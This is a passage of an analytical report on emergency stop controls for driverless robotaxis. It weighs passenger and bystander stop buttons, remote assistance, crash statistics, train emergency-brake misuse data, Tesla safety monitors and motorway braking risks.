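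Steering wheels and pedals are standard, and nearly every firefighter already knows how to use them, which is a strong reason to keep them. But Dwiggins's request does not depend on them, because a crew could immobilise any driverless vehicle without a pedal if every one had the same switch in the same place. Texas now requires companies to have emergency response plans, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026), but unless the plans match, crews will still have to work out which one applies.

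### A stop button on the outside

A bystander is even less likely than a firefighter to know the right phone number. *By LAW, autonomous vehicles need an external EMERGENCY STOP button!* (Weinstein, 2025) calls for an obvious button on the outside of every self-driving vehicle without a safety driver. The button would work only while the vehicle is stationary or moving slowly. Lauren Weinstein, who runs a long-standing internet privacy mailing list, argues that people can warn a human driver of a hazard by banging on the window and shouting, but may need an app or a phone call to stop a driverless car, and by then it may be too late. He gives no cases, but one might be a cyclist who has fallen under the bumper of a car that is about to pull away.

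Limiting the button to low speeds removes much of the usual objection to direct brake controls. Braking hard at 65 miles per hour is dangerous if nobody has checked the traffic behind, but keeping a stopped car from moving is much safer, except in places such as a level crossing. Weinstein does not specify whether his button would send a request to the ADS or act on the brakes. A direct connection to the brakes would be fairly safe at these speeds and would still work if the ADS had failed.

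One objection to a stop button is that strangers could press it. A bored teenager could hold up one car after another, and a robber could keep a passenger from getting away. Some robotaxi passengers have already complained of threats from strangers. Still, people can usually stop a driverless car already by standing in front of it. The button would add the most risk if the car stayed stopped after the stranger walked away, because one person could then block a whole street in a few minutes.

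A designer could make the public button work only while someone holds it down, and give emergency crews a key that keeps the vehicle stopped. Fire crews in many places already have keys that let them control a building's lifts. A hold-down button would deal with most pranks, but a robber could still keep it pressed. Remote staff could check the vehicle's outside cameras and let the vehicle move again, though they would sometimes do this when a bystander had good reason to stop it.

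### What remote staff can do instead

Remote assistance is the main alternative to giving people on the scene more control. Remote staff can help passengers and order the vehicle to pull over, and at Waymo they can also authorise manual mode for a police officer. The Los Angeles Times reports that Waymo told US Senator Ed Markey in February 2026 that it has a specialised team that coordinates with first responders. Remote staff may notice a problem before anyone calls. When a woman gave birth in a Waymo in San Francisco, the car detected unusual activity, and a remote assistant checked on her and contacted 911.

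But remote staff cannot physically help anyone, whereas a taxi driver can shake a sleeping passenger awake. When Ditto Kasendar fell asleep on a six-minute Waymo ride, an assistant tried repeatedly to wake him through the speakers before calling 911. Los Angeles firefighters opened the door nearly an hour after his trip had ended.

Waymo's staff also don't steer, so they rely on the ADS to carry out their advice, and if it can't, somebody has to go to the car. Remote driving lets staff move the car without going to it, and Baidu already uses it. Tesla has told NHTSA that its staff occasionally move vehicles remotely after crashes or to avoid obstacles. The Next Web's *Trump DOT proposes dropping the brake pedal requirement for fully autonomous vehicles* reports that Tesla disclosed two crashes in which staff were controlling its vehicles remotely at low speed. We can't easily judge how bad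 that record is without knowing how often Tesla's staff drive remotely.

Companies may prepare their remote assistance staff quite differently. Senator Markey asked NHTSA to investigate remote assistance after finding that companies' policies, standards and qualifications for these staff "vary widely" (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). AAMVA's proposed driving credential would set a minimum standard for anyone who controls a vehicle remotely. It is less clear whether the credential would cover staff who only advise the ADS, since AAMVA refers to remote operators who "manage any vehicle functions".

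Remote help is also least dependable when a whole fleet breaks down at once. AAMVA says that remote braking should never be the only way to brake a vehicle, and NHTSA agrees. According to the law firm Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles*, the pedal proposal would require systems on board the vehicle to activate the brakes, so a manufacturer could not rely on a signal from outside. But the ADS itself would count as such a system, so a vehicle could meet this requirement without any brake control that a passenger or a firefighter could use.

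## The case against passenger control

Some people would not let passengers brake a driverless vehicle, because it can brake itself. In the strict version, passengers cannot affect the vehicle's motion and can only call for help. In a milder version, they can send a stop request, but the automated driving system or the company's staff may delay or refuse it.

The milder version of this case, which opposes letting passengers drive but accepts letting them ask for a stop, is far more common. In 2015, Google asked NHTSA how federal rules would apply to a car without a steering wheel or pedals. It argued against giving passengers driving controls because it worried they would try to override the automated driving system and make the car less safe. But Google had already designed pull-over and emergency stop buttons for such a car. Waymo, Tesla and Zoox still take roughly the same position.

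### The crash record

Google's argument depends on the ADS crashing less often than human drivers do. If it does, passengers who interfere with it may make trips more dangerous on average.

The best independent evidence comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin between 2021 and 2024. Outside Austin, the reduction in all crashes ranged from 35% in San Francisco to 76% in Phoenix. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers, though its cars had driven relatively little there.

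Driverless-car companies had to report even trivial bumps to the government, while people often don't report crashes to the police. For *Rise of the machines* (2026), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger therefore read the companies' crash descriptions and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported. That left 64 driverless Waymo crashes in about 50 million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the resulting rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

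Waymo's own figures cover more than five times that distance, with 271.3 million miles driven with nobody at the wheel by June 2026. Waymo calculates that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than average human drivers would have had in the same areas, and 95% fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured someone (about three, compared with about 58 for human drivers). Waymo's method has been peer reviewed. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) applied it to the first 56.7 million miles and found no type of crash in which Waymo did significantly worse than people.

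These results have several limits:

- **Roads.** Waymo's driverless cars did not use freeways during the IIHS study. Human drivers have 22% of their police-reported crashes there, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Waymo's own comparison also leaves freeways out, although the company now carries passengers on them.
- **Deaths.** Waymo says that it has not yet driven far enough to compare fatal crashes separately.
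- **Drivers.** The average human driver is sometimes drunk or looking at a phone. Waymo says nobody has good enough mileage data to compare its cars with sober, attentive drivers alone.
- **Companies.** IIHS could calculate a rate only for Waymo, because other companies do not publish their driverless mileage. Tesla's robotaxis had more accidents than human drivers during their rollout in Austin, Engadget reports.

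Empty cars also complicate the injury figures, because they have no occupants to injure. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, a preprint covering several companies, found that 52.1% of the driverless crashes in its comparison involved an empty car. Someone was hurt in 28.1% of the driverless crashes, against 65.6% of the human-driven ones. When Jang counted only driverless cars with people on board, the injury share rose to 43.8%, so empty cars explained about 42% of the gap. This is a reason to discount the injury figures somewhat, but not to dismiss them, because, as Waymo points out, airbags inflate whether or not a car is empty, and crashes that set off airbags fell by about as much as injury crashes did.

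At least for Waymo on city streets, then, it is fairly safe to say that the ADS crashes less than people do.

### What an average leaves out

The crash studies don't show that a stop button makes the car more dangerous, because they compare an automated driving system (ADS) that does all the driving with people who do all the driving. In a car with a stop button, the ADS still drives, and a passenger tells it to stop on rare occasions. To measure the button's effect, researchers would have to compare the same ADS with and without it, which neither IIHS nor Waymo did. Waymo's safety record also comes from cars that let riders ask to pull over, so it is poor evidence against stop requests.

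The average crash rate is also a poor guide to the rare trips on which someone presses the button. Suppose, with invented numbers, that human drivers would have 20 injury crashes in a million trips and an ADS has four, two of them among 100 trips on which a passenger saw that something was wrong. The ADS is five times safer than people overall, but the risk of an injury crash on those 100 trips is 2%, compared with about two in a million on the others. A passenger who could pick out the 100 trips would be right to want a button, however low the average risk.

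Real passengers may be much worse at recognizing the situations that call for a stop. They will sometimes press the button when the ADS is handling a situation well. The button's value depends on how often that happens and how much harm a needless stop causes.

The crash record is a stronger argument against manual takeover than against a stop button. The human drivers in these studies had been driving since the start of the trip, whereas a passenger would take over in the middle of traffic they might not have been watching. That passenger would probably do worse than the average human driver, and the automated driving system already does better than that average.

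The crash data also give a reason to let the ADS choose when and where to stop. Waymo's advantage over human drivers is smallest in rear-end crashes. Its cars had 88 of these with injuries, 48% fewer than the roughly 169 human drivers would have had, compared with 96% fewer at intersections. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymos ran into the vehicle in front 91% less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40% less often. An ADS has limited control over the driver behind it, and letting a passenger make it brake at once, anywhere, would give that driver more chances to hit it.

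### Passengers who are in no state to decide

Robotaxis are useful partly because they carry people who cannot or should not drive, such as children and people who are drunk, asleep or ill. Google's worry about passengers overriding the automated driving system is more serious when the passenger is drunk. NHTSA has raised a similar concern about passengers misusing a brake pedal.

Sleeping passengers are the best documented group. Police and firefighters in Austin get so many calls about them that they have a name for these incidents, "sleepers". According to Austin officials cited by the Los Angeles Times, there were 99 calls in Waymo's first nine months in Austin and 250 such incidents in San Francisco in 2025. San Francisco officials did not disclose any numbers.

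This is rare relative to the number of rides. Waymo gave 15 million rides in 2025 across all its cities. If a fifth of them were in San Francisco, 250 incidents would be about one for every 12,000 rides. The number of sleeping passengers is certainly higher, because no one calls 911 about those who wake up when staff speak to them. Robotaxi companies do not publish figures on either group.

Sleeping passengers are a reason not to rely on a stop button, but not much of a reason to remove it. A sleeping person will not press it, except perhaps by leaning on it, and a short countdown with a chance to cancel would catch many accidental presses. But a company cannot count the passenger as one of its safety measures, because a car that is safe only when somebody on board notices a fault and reacts is not safe enough to carry a sleeping person home.

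Drunk passengers and children may press the button for a bad reason, and the danger depends on what the button does. If it lets a drunk passenger take over the driving, that passenger becomes a drunk driver. If it brakes the car directly, the passenger could also cause a crash. If it only asks the car to stop, the main remaining danger is what the passenger does after getting out.

A taxi driver would not normally let a very drunk person out on the hard shoulder of a motorway at night. Remote staff could exercise the same judgement by talking to the passenger while the car drives to the next exit. At least two women have given birth in Waymos, and a call could also help a passenger in labour, who might press the button in pain when she would be better off continuing to the hospital.

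These examples justify delaying the stop and talking to the passenger first. They are a much weaker reason to refuse outright, since almost any passenger can safely get out somewhere within a few minutes. A company that could refuse could also overrule a sober adult, and its staff may find it hard to tell over a loudspeaker whether someone is drunk or just frightened.

### Trapped by a stopped car

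Some passengers are in danger because the car has stopped. In January 2026, Doug Fulop and two other people were riding through San Francisco at night in a Waymo when a man crossed in front of it, turned back and began screaming at them. The man punched the windows, tried to lift the car and said he wanted to kill the passengers for giving money to a robot, according to *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack* (2026), a New York Times report carried by The Star.

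The car would not drive away with a person so close to it. Fulop's group called 911 and Waymo's support line. Waymo said it would not direct the car to move while someone was standing nearby, and that the passengers would be fine with the doors locked. They could not take over the driving, and getting out seemed unsafe because the man was trying to open the doors. After about six minutes, bystanders began cheering the attacker on, which distracted him, and he moved far enough away for the car to leave. A police report supported Fulop's account, and Waymo called the incident a "rare occurrence".

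People outside driverless cars had harassed passengers before. *SF couple describes feeling 'trapped' riding in Waymo driverless car* (Pena, 2024) reports that in February 2024 a man tried to cover the sensors of a Waymo carrying Robert Moreno and his husband. Later that year, two men stood in front of another Waymo on Mission Street and demanded the phone number of the woman inside, according to KQED. In Los Angeles, five men on e-bikes surrounded the car carrying Anders Sorman-Nilsson, a technology author, and banged on its windows for about five minutes.

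Opponents of stop controls can argue that these passengers suffered because other people could make the car stop, so nobody should add more ways to stop it. This is a fair objection to a button on the outside of the car but a less convincing one to a button inside. In all four cases, people outside were holding up the car. In Fulop's case, the ADS stopped the car without anyone pressing a button, so removing Pull Over from his car would have made no difference.

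Fulop had no way to make the car drive away. His case could support manual takeover, since a taxi driver would probably have driven off. But a frightened passenger at the wheel might run someone over, and Waymo's rule against moving protects the people standing around the car, including those who mean no harm. It may be better to let trained staff check the cameras and then back the car away or steer it around an attacker at walking pace. Waymo's staff only advise the ADS, so the company would have to change either its software or the role of its staff. Fulop says he will avoid Waymo's cars at night unless the company changes its policy.

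Other passengers in the same position preferred having no driver. Sorman-Nilsson felt safe behind locked doors and thought a human driver might have panicked, escalated the confrontation or made him hand over his wallet. Amina Green, the woman on Mission Street, said she felt like "a sitting duck" but still considered Waymo safer than ride-hailing, where drivers had made her uncomfortable. Both were defending cars that nobody on board can drive, but neither argued that passengers should be unable to ask for a stop.

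If a passenger presses an emergency button and a stranger then approaches, the car should be able to leave again quickly. The rule suggested in the 2019 industry paper, that the car must stay put until staff release it, is sensible after a cabin fire but could trap passengers during an attack. An emergency stop should probably open a call to staff automatically, so that they could approve a restart within seconds.

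### Blame for pressing, or for not pressing

A stop button also lets other people blame the passenger for a crash. Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, describes the general problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a "moral crumple zone", a person who had little control over an automated system takes the blame for an accident, which protects the system's reputation and its maker. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447, after which much of the blame fell on operators and pilots.

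Many people see the same pattern in the death of Elaine Herzberg, whom an Uber test car hit in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable but charged Rafaela Vasquez, the car's safety driver. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Vasquez had a duty to watch the road, and investigators found that she had been streaming a television programme on her phone. A robotaxi passenger has no such duty, so blaming one for a crash would be more unfair.

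A stop button could expose passengers to blame whether or not they press it. If they press it and another car runs into the stopped vehicle, the company could say that they caused the crash. If they don't and the vehicle drives into floodwater, the company could ask why they did nothing. Something like the second case has already happened in public opinion, when commentators quickly pointed out that Mike Johns did not seem to have tapped Pull Over, although the software had gone wrong.

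Courts might not hold passengers responsible for failing to press a stop button. In 2022, British law reformers advised the government that people in a vehicle with nobody in charge of it should count simply as passengers, with a licensed company responsible for the trip. In the United States, courts in some states have reduced the compensation of passengers who failed to warn a driver of an obvious danger. A company could try to argue that the same rule applies to passengers who don't press a stop button, but it would have to show that the danger was obvious to someone who had no reason to be watching the road.

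Passenger controls could also put drunk passengers at legal risk, because many American states punish people for being drunk while in "actual physical control" of a vehicle, even if they are not driving it. The law professor William Widen and the engineer Marilyn Wolf argue, in *Law as a Design Consideration for Automated Vehicles Suitable to Transport Intoxicated Persons*, that designers need to consider such laws. A working steering wheel is the clearest problem, because a drunk passenger could drive with it. A button that only sends the ADS a request to stop gives the passenger much less control. It would be odd to treat someone as a driver for pressing it, but legislators could settle the question in advance.

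The risk of unfair blame grows with the power passengers have. A person who takes the wheel becomes responsible for much of what follows. When a passenger only requests a stop, the automated driving system still carries it out, so the company should be responsible for how the system does it. Removing the button would protect passengers from blame but leave them unable to act when they are in danger. Legislators could instead protect anyone who presses the button in good faith, as many places already do for bystanders who give first aid, and still hold people liable for stopping a car as a prank.

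## Whether passengers would press the button for good reason

Passengers who press a stop button in good faith can still be wrong, and some people will press it as a joke. How much this matters depends on the share of presses made for good reason and the harm a needless stop does.

### A break-even rule

Passengers often have to decide before they know what is happening. A car that moves sharply towards the next lane may be about to hit something, or it may be avoiding a cyclist whom the passenger hasn't seen. There are four possible outcomes:

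| | Stopping would prevent harm | Stopping would prevent nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **Passenger presses** | Needed stop, which avoids harm H | Needless stop, which causes harm h |
| **Passenger doesn't press** | Missed stop, so the harm happens | The trip goes on as it should |

Here, a stop counts as "needed" only if it makes things better, and stopping can make an emergency worse. During a stabbing on a New York subway train in 2010, someone pulled the emergency brake and trapped everyone in a dark tunnel with the attacker, according to Gothamist's *Why riders can easily trip emergency brakes on NYC's subway trains* (2024). The train should have kept going. The rule below doesn't cover passengers who simply want to get out, because they can ask for an ordinary pull-over.

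Let p be the share of presses that are needed. On average, each press avoids harm of pH and causes harm of (1 − p)h. The presses do more good than harm when pH is larger than (1 − p)h, or equivalently, when p is larger than h/(H + h).

Some made-up figures show how the rule works. If a needed stop avoids 20 units of harm and a needless one causes one unit, the break-even share is 1/21, or about 5%, so the button would be just worth having even if 19 in every 20 presses were needless. Stopping in a motorway lane is more dangerous. If a needless stop there causes 10 units of harm and a needed one still avoids 20, at least a third of presses have to be needed.

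Missed stops don't appear in the rule because a passenger who fails to press the button is no worse off than one who has no button. But missed stops matter once designers try to discourage needless presses, because the same measures can discourage needed ones.

Because danger is rare, most presses may be needless even when passengers are observant. Suppose that ten trips in a million need a stop and passengers press the button on nine of them. If they also press needlessly on one trip in 10,000, they add about 100 needless presses, so only about 8% of all presses are needed. If the automated driving system (ADS) improved until only one trip in a million needed a stop, that share would fall below 1%, even if passengers judged danger just as well. Emergencies inside the cabin would limit this fall, because better driving doesn't prevent them.

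### What happens on trains

Railways have let ordinary passengers stop vehicles for much longer, and some of their figures are discouraging. People pulled emergency brakes on the New York subway more than 1,700 times in 2023, but only 30 of those pulls were for legitimate emergencies. Janno Lieber, who heads the Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), gave these numbers in a radio interview covered in amNewYork's *MTA chief says most subway emergency brake pulls are caused by vandals*. FOX 5 New York's *Pranksters pulling emergency brakes on subways pose real danger to passengers* puts the total at 1,748 and the resulting delays at more than 7,365, or about four per pull.

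If under 2% of pulls are needed, the average needed stop has to avoid about 57 times as much harm as a needless one causes for the button to do more good than harm. That is possible if needed stops sometimes save lives and needless ones only make people late, but needless stops can also lead to injuries. In January 2024, vandals pulled the brake on a train in Manhattan and the crew had to take it out of service. On its way to the yard, the train passed a red signal and collided with another train, injuring 26 passengers. Gothamist attributes the resulting derailment to an apparent mistake by the operator, so the vandals were not the only cause.

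The count of 30 also depends on what the MTA considers legitimate. It advises riders to pull the brake only when the train's movement puts people in immediate danger, such as when someone is caught in the doors. For most fires, crimes and medical problems, it wants them to use the intercom, amNewYork reports. Yet an MTA spokesperson told Gothamist that a "medical episode" was a good reason to pull the brake. The MTA itself seems unsure, so it is hard to blame a rider who pulls the brake because someone is having a heart attack.

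British figures have the same problem. Passengers on Greater Anglia trains set off 89 emergency alarms between 1 April and 4 September 2021, causing 1,032 minutes of delay. RailStaff reports that the company classed most of these as malicious, but that 13% came from people who wanted help. South Western Railway counted 176 incorrect activations in the six months to May 2022, according to Rail Business Daily's *People needlessly setting off alarms held up trains for 30 hours*. In one of the company's examples, reported in Dorset View (2022), a passenger who was genuinely worried about an unattended bag set off the alarm and delayed the train by 17 minutes.

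Train passengers in Britain activated communication, door and emergency alarms more than 8,500 times in the year to August 2019, up from just over 7,000 two years earlier (BBC News' *Train emergency alarm delays rise as more passengers call for help*). The alarms caused more than 174,000 minutes of delays, or about 20 minutes per alarm. One of these alarms went off on a train so crowded that passengers were struggling to breathe.

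The trains of London's Docklands Light Railway drive themselves, so they are a closer comparison with robotaxis. Transport for London said that passengers who had missed their stop set off at least 25 alarms there in 2023, and that it had recorded no reason for the other 189 (reply reproduced by the blog clondoner92, 2024). Some missed stops are the railway's fault. *Transport for London Advises Wheelchair Users To Use The Emergency Passenger Alarm* (clondoner92, 2024) reports that wheelchair users on Transport for London's other lines are told to use the alarm if nobody brings a ramp to let them off. Another railway would count this as misuse.

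In India, many passengers deliberately stop trains without an emergency. They pull the alarm chain because they or their friends are late, or because they want to get on or off between scheduled stops. Central Railway, one of the country's regional railways, registered 11,434 cases of misuse between April 2023 and June 2024 (Free Press Journal's *Central Railway Registers Over 11,000 Cases Of Alarm Chain Misuse*). On another line, a man stopped an express in October 2025 to fetch a phone he had dropped out of the window, and he now faces prosecution (Konkan Railway's *Case Registered for Misuse of Alarm Chain Pulling on Mangala Express*). These reports cover only misuse, so we can't work out from them what share of pulls were needed.

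Robotaxi passengers have less reason than train passengers to misuse a stop button. An unneeded stop mostly delays the passenger who caused it, the company knows who booked the ride, and a passenger who has dropped a phone can ask for an ordinary pull-over. But robotaxi passengers can see the road, and a safe manoeuvre may frighten them into pressing the button. Train passengers seldom see the track ahead, so few stop a train because they dislike the driving. The share of presses that are needed would probably be higher than on the New York subway, but the train figures give no reason to expect it to reach the third required for a sudden stop on a motorway.

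### Why some trains don't stop at once

New York's emergency brake stops the train immediately, wherever it is. European main-line trains work differently. CEN's *Railway applications* (2022), a standard from the European standards committee, sets out roughly this sequence:

1. A passenger pulls the handle, which stays in its new position. Within one second, a light beside it flashes and an alarm sounds.
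2. Within two seconds of the pull, the driver gets an alarm too.
3. When the driver acknowledges it, the passenger's light changes from flashing to steady and the sound stops. The driver and the passenger (or staff on board) can then talk.
4. The driver may keep the train moving until it reaches a safe place to stop.
5. The train stops automatically if it is at a platform, or if the driver doesn't acknowledge the alarm.

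Railway News' *Europe's Smart Rail Alarms* explains that a driver might delay stopping because the train is in a tunnel. If there is a fire on board, passengers can get out far more easily at a station, and firefighters can reach them there. Passengers may also leave a stopped train without waiting for help. An audit by the MTA's inspector general found 46 cases over nine years in which New York passengers got out onto the tracks during delays, according to Trains' *Report calls for better efforts to prevent 'self-evacuation'* (2025).

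Katsuo Kurabayashi, an engineering professor at New York University, told FOX 5 New York that subway riders should have an alarm instead of a direct brake, and that the driver should brake only after checking that the alarm is genuine. This would give passengers less control than the European standard, under which the train stops if the driver does nothing.

A needed stop does less good if it comes late, but a needless one does much less harm if the vehicle has reached a safe place. Suppose that waiting for a motorway exit cuts the benefit of a needed stop from 20 units to 15 and the harm of a needless one from 10 to 1. The break-even share of needed stops then falls from 33% to about 6%. This is a good argument for letting the ADS choose where to stop, particularly on fast roads.

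Delaying the stop is dangerous if the driver or ADS controlling the delay has failed. Under the European standard, a train stops if the driver doesn't acknowledge the request, so it would still stop if the driver had collapsed. A robotaxi with a second computer for braking could likewise stop if the ADS didn't acknowledge the press within a couple of seconds. This would work if the ADS had stopped responding, but not if it acknowledged the press and then kept circling a car park.

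### Tesla's safety monitors in Austin

When Tesla started its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, it put an employee in the front passenger seat of each car to watch the road and stop the car if necessary. These safety monitors had a great advantage over passengers because watching was their job, so their record is a rough guide to how well people use a stop control under good conditions.

In the best-known case, the monitor in a Tesla robotaxi pressed "Stop in Lane" as a delivery truck reversed into the space where the car was turning in to drop off Dave Lee, a Tesla investor who was filming the ride. The car didn't react to the truck, although its reversing lights were on. Futurism reports that the monitor pressed the button in time to avoid a collision. *Tesla Robotaxi Crime Stopped by Driver*, a flyingpenguin blog post very critical of Tesla, counts about five seconds between the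 monitor noticing the problem and touching the screen.

Five seconds would have been too long in faster traffic, but the monitor may have been waiting to see whether the car would brake by itself. For anyone with a stop button, waiting a little longer avoids some needless stops but leaves less time for a needed stop to help. A passenger who looks up from a phone will usually be slower still, because they first have to work out what is happening.

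In another video from the first days, a robotaxi started to turn left, wobbled and went straight on into a lane for oncoming traffic, where it stayed for about six seconds (Carrier Management (2025)). It then crossed a double yellow line into another left-turn lane, according to Fortune (2025), so the monitor evidently didn't stop it. That may have been right, because stopping would have left the car facing oncoming traffic. Electrek's *Awkward Tesla Robotaxi incident proves optics over safety* (2025) argues that Tesla made its cars less safe by moving the monitor out of the driver's seat, where they could have steered as well as braked.

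In July a robotaxi drove towards an oncoming train. Elias Martinez, who runs a community project that tracks Tesla's driving software, told Fortune (2025) that this near miss showed the service was nowhere near safe enough to run without monitors. A few weeks later, a car circled a busy car park looking for the exit while its monitor did nothing to stop it. *A Tesla Robotaxi Kept Driving In Circles, Stumped By A Parking Lot* (Dnistran, 2025) notes that the passenger was on his 16th robotaxi ride. The monitor may have thought that the car would find the exit without help, or that a stopped car would be a bigger nuisance than a circling one.

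Monitors sometimes did more than stop the car. After one drop-off, a monitor took over the driving, and Futurism says it is unclear why he didn't leave this to a remote operator. By January 2026, some Austin cars were carrying passengers without a monitor on board, while Tesla staff followed in other cars, according to The Drive's *The Tesla Robotaxis Roaming Austin Without Safety Monitors Are Accompanied by Cars* (2026).

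None of these cases clearly shows a monitor stopping the car for no reason. This is encouraging, but most of them come from videos that passengers chose to post, and passengers are probably less likely to post a video of a needless stop on a quiet street. We can't work out how often monitors stopped the cars, or how often they were right to do so.

Tesla's monitors in the San Francisco Bay Area sit in the driver's seat and can take full control. For Sherwood News' *Confessions of a (former) robotaxi hater*, the reporter Rani Molla asked them how often they intervened, and none would say. On one of her own rides, the monitor took over because he thought he knew a faster route. The system then wouldn't switch back on, and for the rest of the ride the screen displayed a message about finding a place to pull over. Another car went around a roundabout three times before Molla asked the monitor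 to drive. Neither intervention prevented a crash, although Molla's request was reasonable.

The best evidence would be a robotaxi company's own count of button presses, with the passengers' reasons checked against the car's recordings. That count would still omit the times when passengers should have pressed the button and didn't. Researchers could measure those in a driving simulator by mixing real hazards with manoeuvres that only look dangerous, then recording when people press and how long they take. To be realistic, most of the simulated trips would have to contain no hazard, since people who expect trouble will react faster than ordinary passengers.

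### Deterring needless presses

The 2019 industry paper on emergency stops separates misuse, which comes from misunderstanding the system, from abuse, which is deliberate. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium also expected that developers might need policies like those that railways apply to their emergency stops. Misuse and abuse need different remedies. Clear labels can help someone who has mistaken the emergency button for the ordinary one, and a fine might deter a vandal.

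A deterrent is useful if it prevents many more needless presses than needed ones. Suppose two of every 100 presses are needed, roughly as in New York. If each needed press avoids 20 units of harm and each needless press causes one, as assumed earlier, the button avoids 40 units and causes 98. If a cover prevented 80% of the needless presses and 10% of the needed ones, the button would avoid 36 units and cause about 20. A deterrent that prevented the same percentage of both would not change the share of presses that are needed.

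Covers and two-step controls mainly prevent accidental presses. They delay an alert adult by perhaps a second, but a small child might not manage them at all. New York's older subway cars have a hanging brake cord, while riders on newer ones must open a compartment to reach the brake handle. The MTA could compare how often people pull the brake on each type, which would be an easy way to test whether covers work.

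Fines have a poor record of deterring people who have a strong reason to stop the vehicle. In India, misusing the alarm chain can bring up to a year in prison, a fine of 1,000 rupees (about $11) or both. Central Railway prosecuted 9,657 people over its 11,434 cases and collected an average of about 650 rupees from each. Even so, police in the Delhi division alone arrested more than 5,100 people for misuse in 2025 (Patriot's *Over 5,100 people held for misuse of alarm chain*). On North Central Railway, monthly arrests ranged from 423 to 617 between April and September of that year (ETV Bharat's *Alarm Chain Pulling Incidents Raise Concerns For Travellers’ Safety*). An Indian MP suggested tougher penalties in 2014, but the railways ministry replied that it had no such plans (Lok Sabha's *Chain Pulling* (2014)).

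In New York the fine is only $100, and the vandals in the January 2024 case got away. The MTA hopes that cameras in every subway car will help it catch vandals. Robotaxis already have cameras and a record of who booked the ride, so a fine would be easier to enforce. But a passenger who smells something odd doesn't know whether it is a fire, and the threat of a fine gives them a reason to wait. Companies should fine only people who press the button as a prank, and the warning label should make this clear.

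Requiring a call before the vehicle stops would filter out most mistakes but delay every needed stop, so it is better to start the call and the stop together. An Australian inquiry recommended a compromise for emergency door releases on trains, as recorded by BNHCRC, a natural hazards research centre. The release would work only after a delay, during which the guard would hear an alarm, try to speak to the passenger and override the release if there was no emergency. If the guard did nothing, the doors would open. The European standard for urban trains, CEN's *Railway applications*, also provides for a link between the passenger and either the driver or a control centre. A robotaxi company's support staff could do the same job.

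Letting passengers cancel the stop during a countdown has the smallest downside, provided the car starts slowing down during that time, because someone who needs the stop then loses almost nothing. It doesn't help against pranks, since a prankster doesn't want to cancel.

Companies can also reduce needless emergency stops by making the ordinary controls work well. Even trained staff will misuse an emergency control if it gets them a quicker response. *Overuse of emergency/distress calls*, published by Australia's transport safety investigator, the ATSB, describes a confidential report that suburban train drivers called their emergency call button the "jump the queue" button. A radio operator had to cut off a call about an injured passenger to answer another emergency call, which was about a faulty loudspeaker on a train standing at a platform. A robotaxi passenger who has tapped Pull Over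 and seen the car pass several good stopping places will also be tempted to press the emergency button.

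## Whether stopping makes people safer

A passenger can have a good reason to stop a vehicle and still be in more danger once it has stopped. The danger depends on how hard the vehicle brakes, where it stops and how long it stays there. These factors matter little on a slow street, but on a motorway, stopping for a false alarm can cause a crash.

### Stopping from 100 km/h

Suppose a robotaxi is on a motorway at 100 km/h, or 27.8 metres per second. A vehicle that slows at a steady rate *a* from a speed *v* takes *v*/*a* seconds and *v*²/2*a* metres to stop. Hard braking at 6 m/s² therefore takes 4.6 seconds and about 64 metres. Gentle braking at 2 m/s², roughly how hard a considerate driver brakes for a red light, takes about 14 seconds and 193 metres.

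A pull-over stop takes longer because the vehicle has to leave the traffic lane first. If the hard shoulder is free and the vehicle takes five seconds to move onto it at full speed, then brakes gently, it stops after about 19 seconds and 332 metres. Where there is no shoulder, each extra kilometre the vehicle travels to find a place to stop adds 36 seconds.

| | Hard braking in the lane | Gentle in-lane stop | Pull-over stop |
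|---|---|---|---|
| **Time to standstill** | 4.6 seconds | 14 seconds | 19 seconds or more |
| **Distance covered** | 64 m | 193 m | 332 m or more |
| **Risk from behind while braking** | High | Low | Low |
| **Risk from behind once stopped** | High | High | Much lower |
| **Risk to occupants from the braking** | Whiplash and sprains | Small | Small |
| **Getting out** | Into moving traffic | Into moving traffic | Usually possible on the side away from traffic |

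When a robotaxi brakes, the risk of being hit from behind depends on the next driver. If that driver is one second behind, a gap of 28 metres, and takes 1.5 seconds to react, a crash can happen even if both vehicles brake equally hard. At 6 m/s², the car behind hits the robotaxi just under four seconds after the robotaxi starts to slow, at a closing speed of about 32 km/h. A loaded lorry can't brake as hard, so it would hit the robotaxi faster. If the robotaxi brakes at only 2 m/s², the driver behind can avoid a crash by braking at about 2.2 m/s², which is barely harder than gentle braking.

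Gentle braking protects the driver immediately behind, but not drivers who arrive after the robotaxi has stopped. At 100 km/h, each of them needs about 106 metres to react and stop. A busy motorway lane carries a vehicle roughly every two seconds, so in ten minutes about 300 drivers would have to stop or steer around the robotaxi, and a single driver looking at a phone could cause a crash.

A vehicle at 40 km/h stops in about 10 metres if it brakes hard and about 31 metres if it brakes gently. A driver behind it at the same speed needs only about 27 metres to react and stop, so stopping in the lane on an ordinary city street is mostly a nuisance. Testing a stop button only in the city could easily mislead a designer into thinking it was safe everywhere.

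### A fire and a false alarm

A robotaxi run by the Chinese company Pony.ai caught fire on a Beijing road in May 2025, injuring no one, according to The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. If a fire is in the cabin, passengers need to get out quickly. Braking hard in the lane stops the car about nine seconds sooner than a gentle stop would, but passengers then have to climb out between moving vehicles, possibly in smoke.

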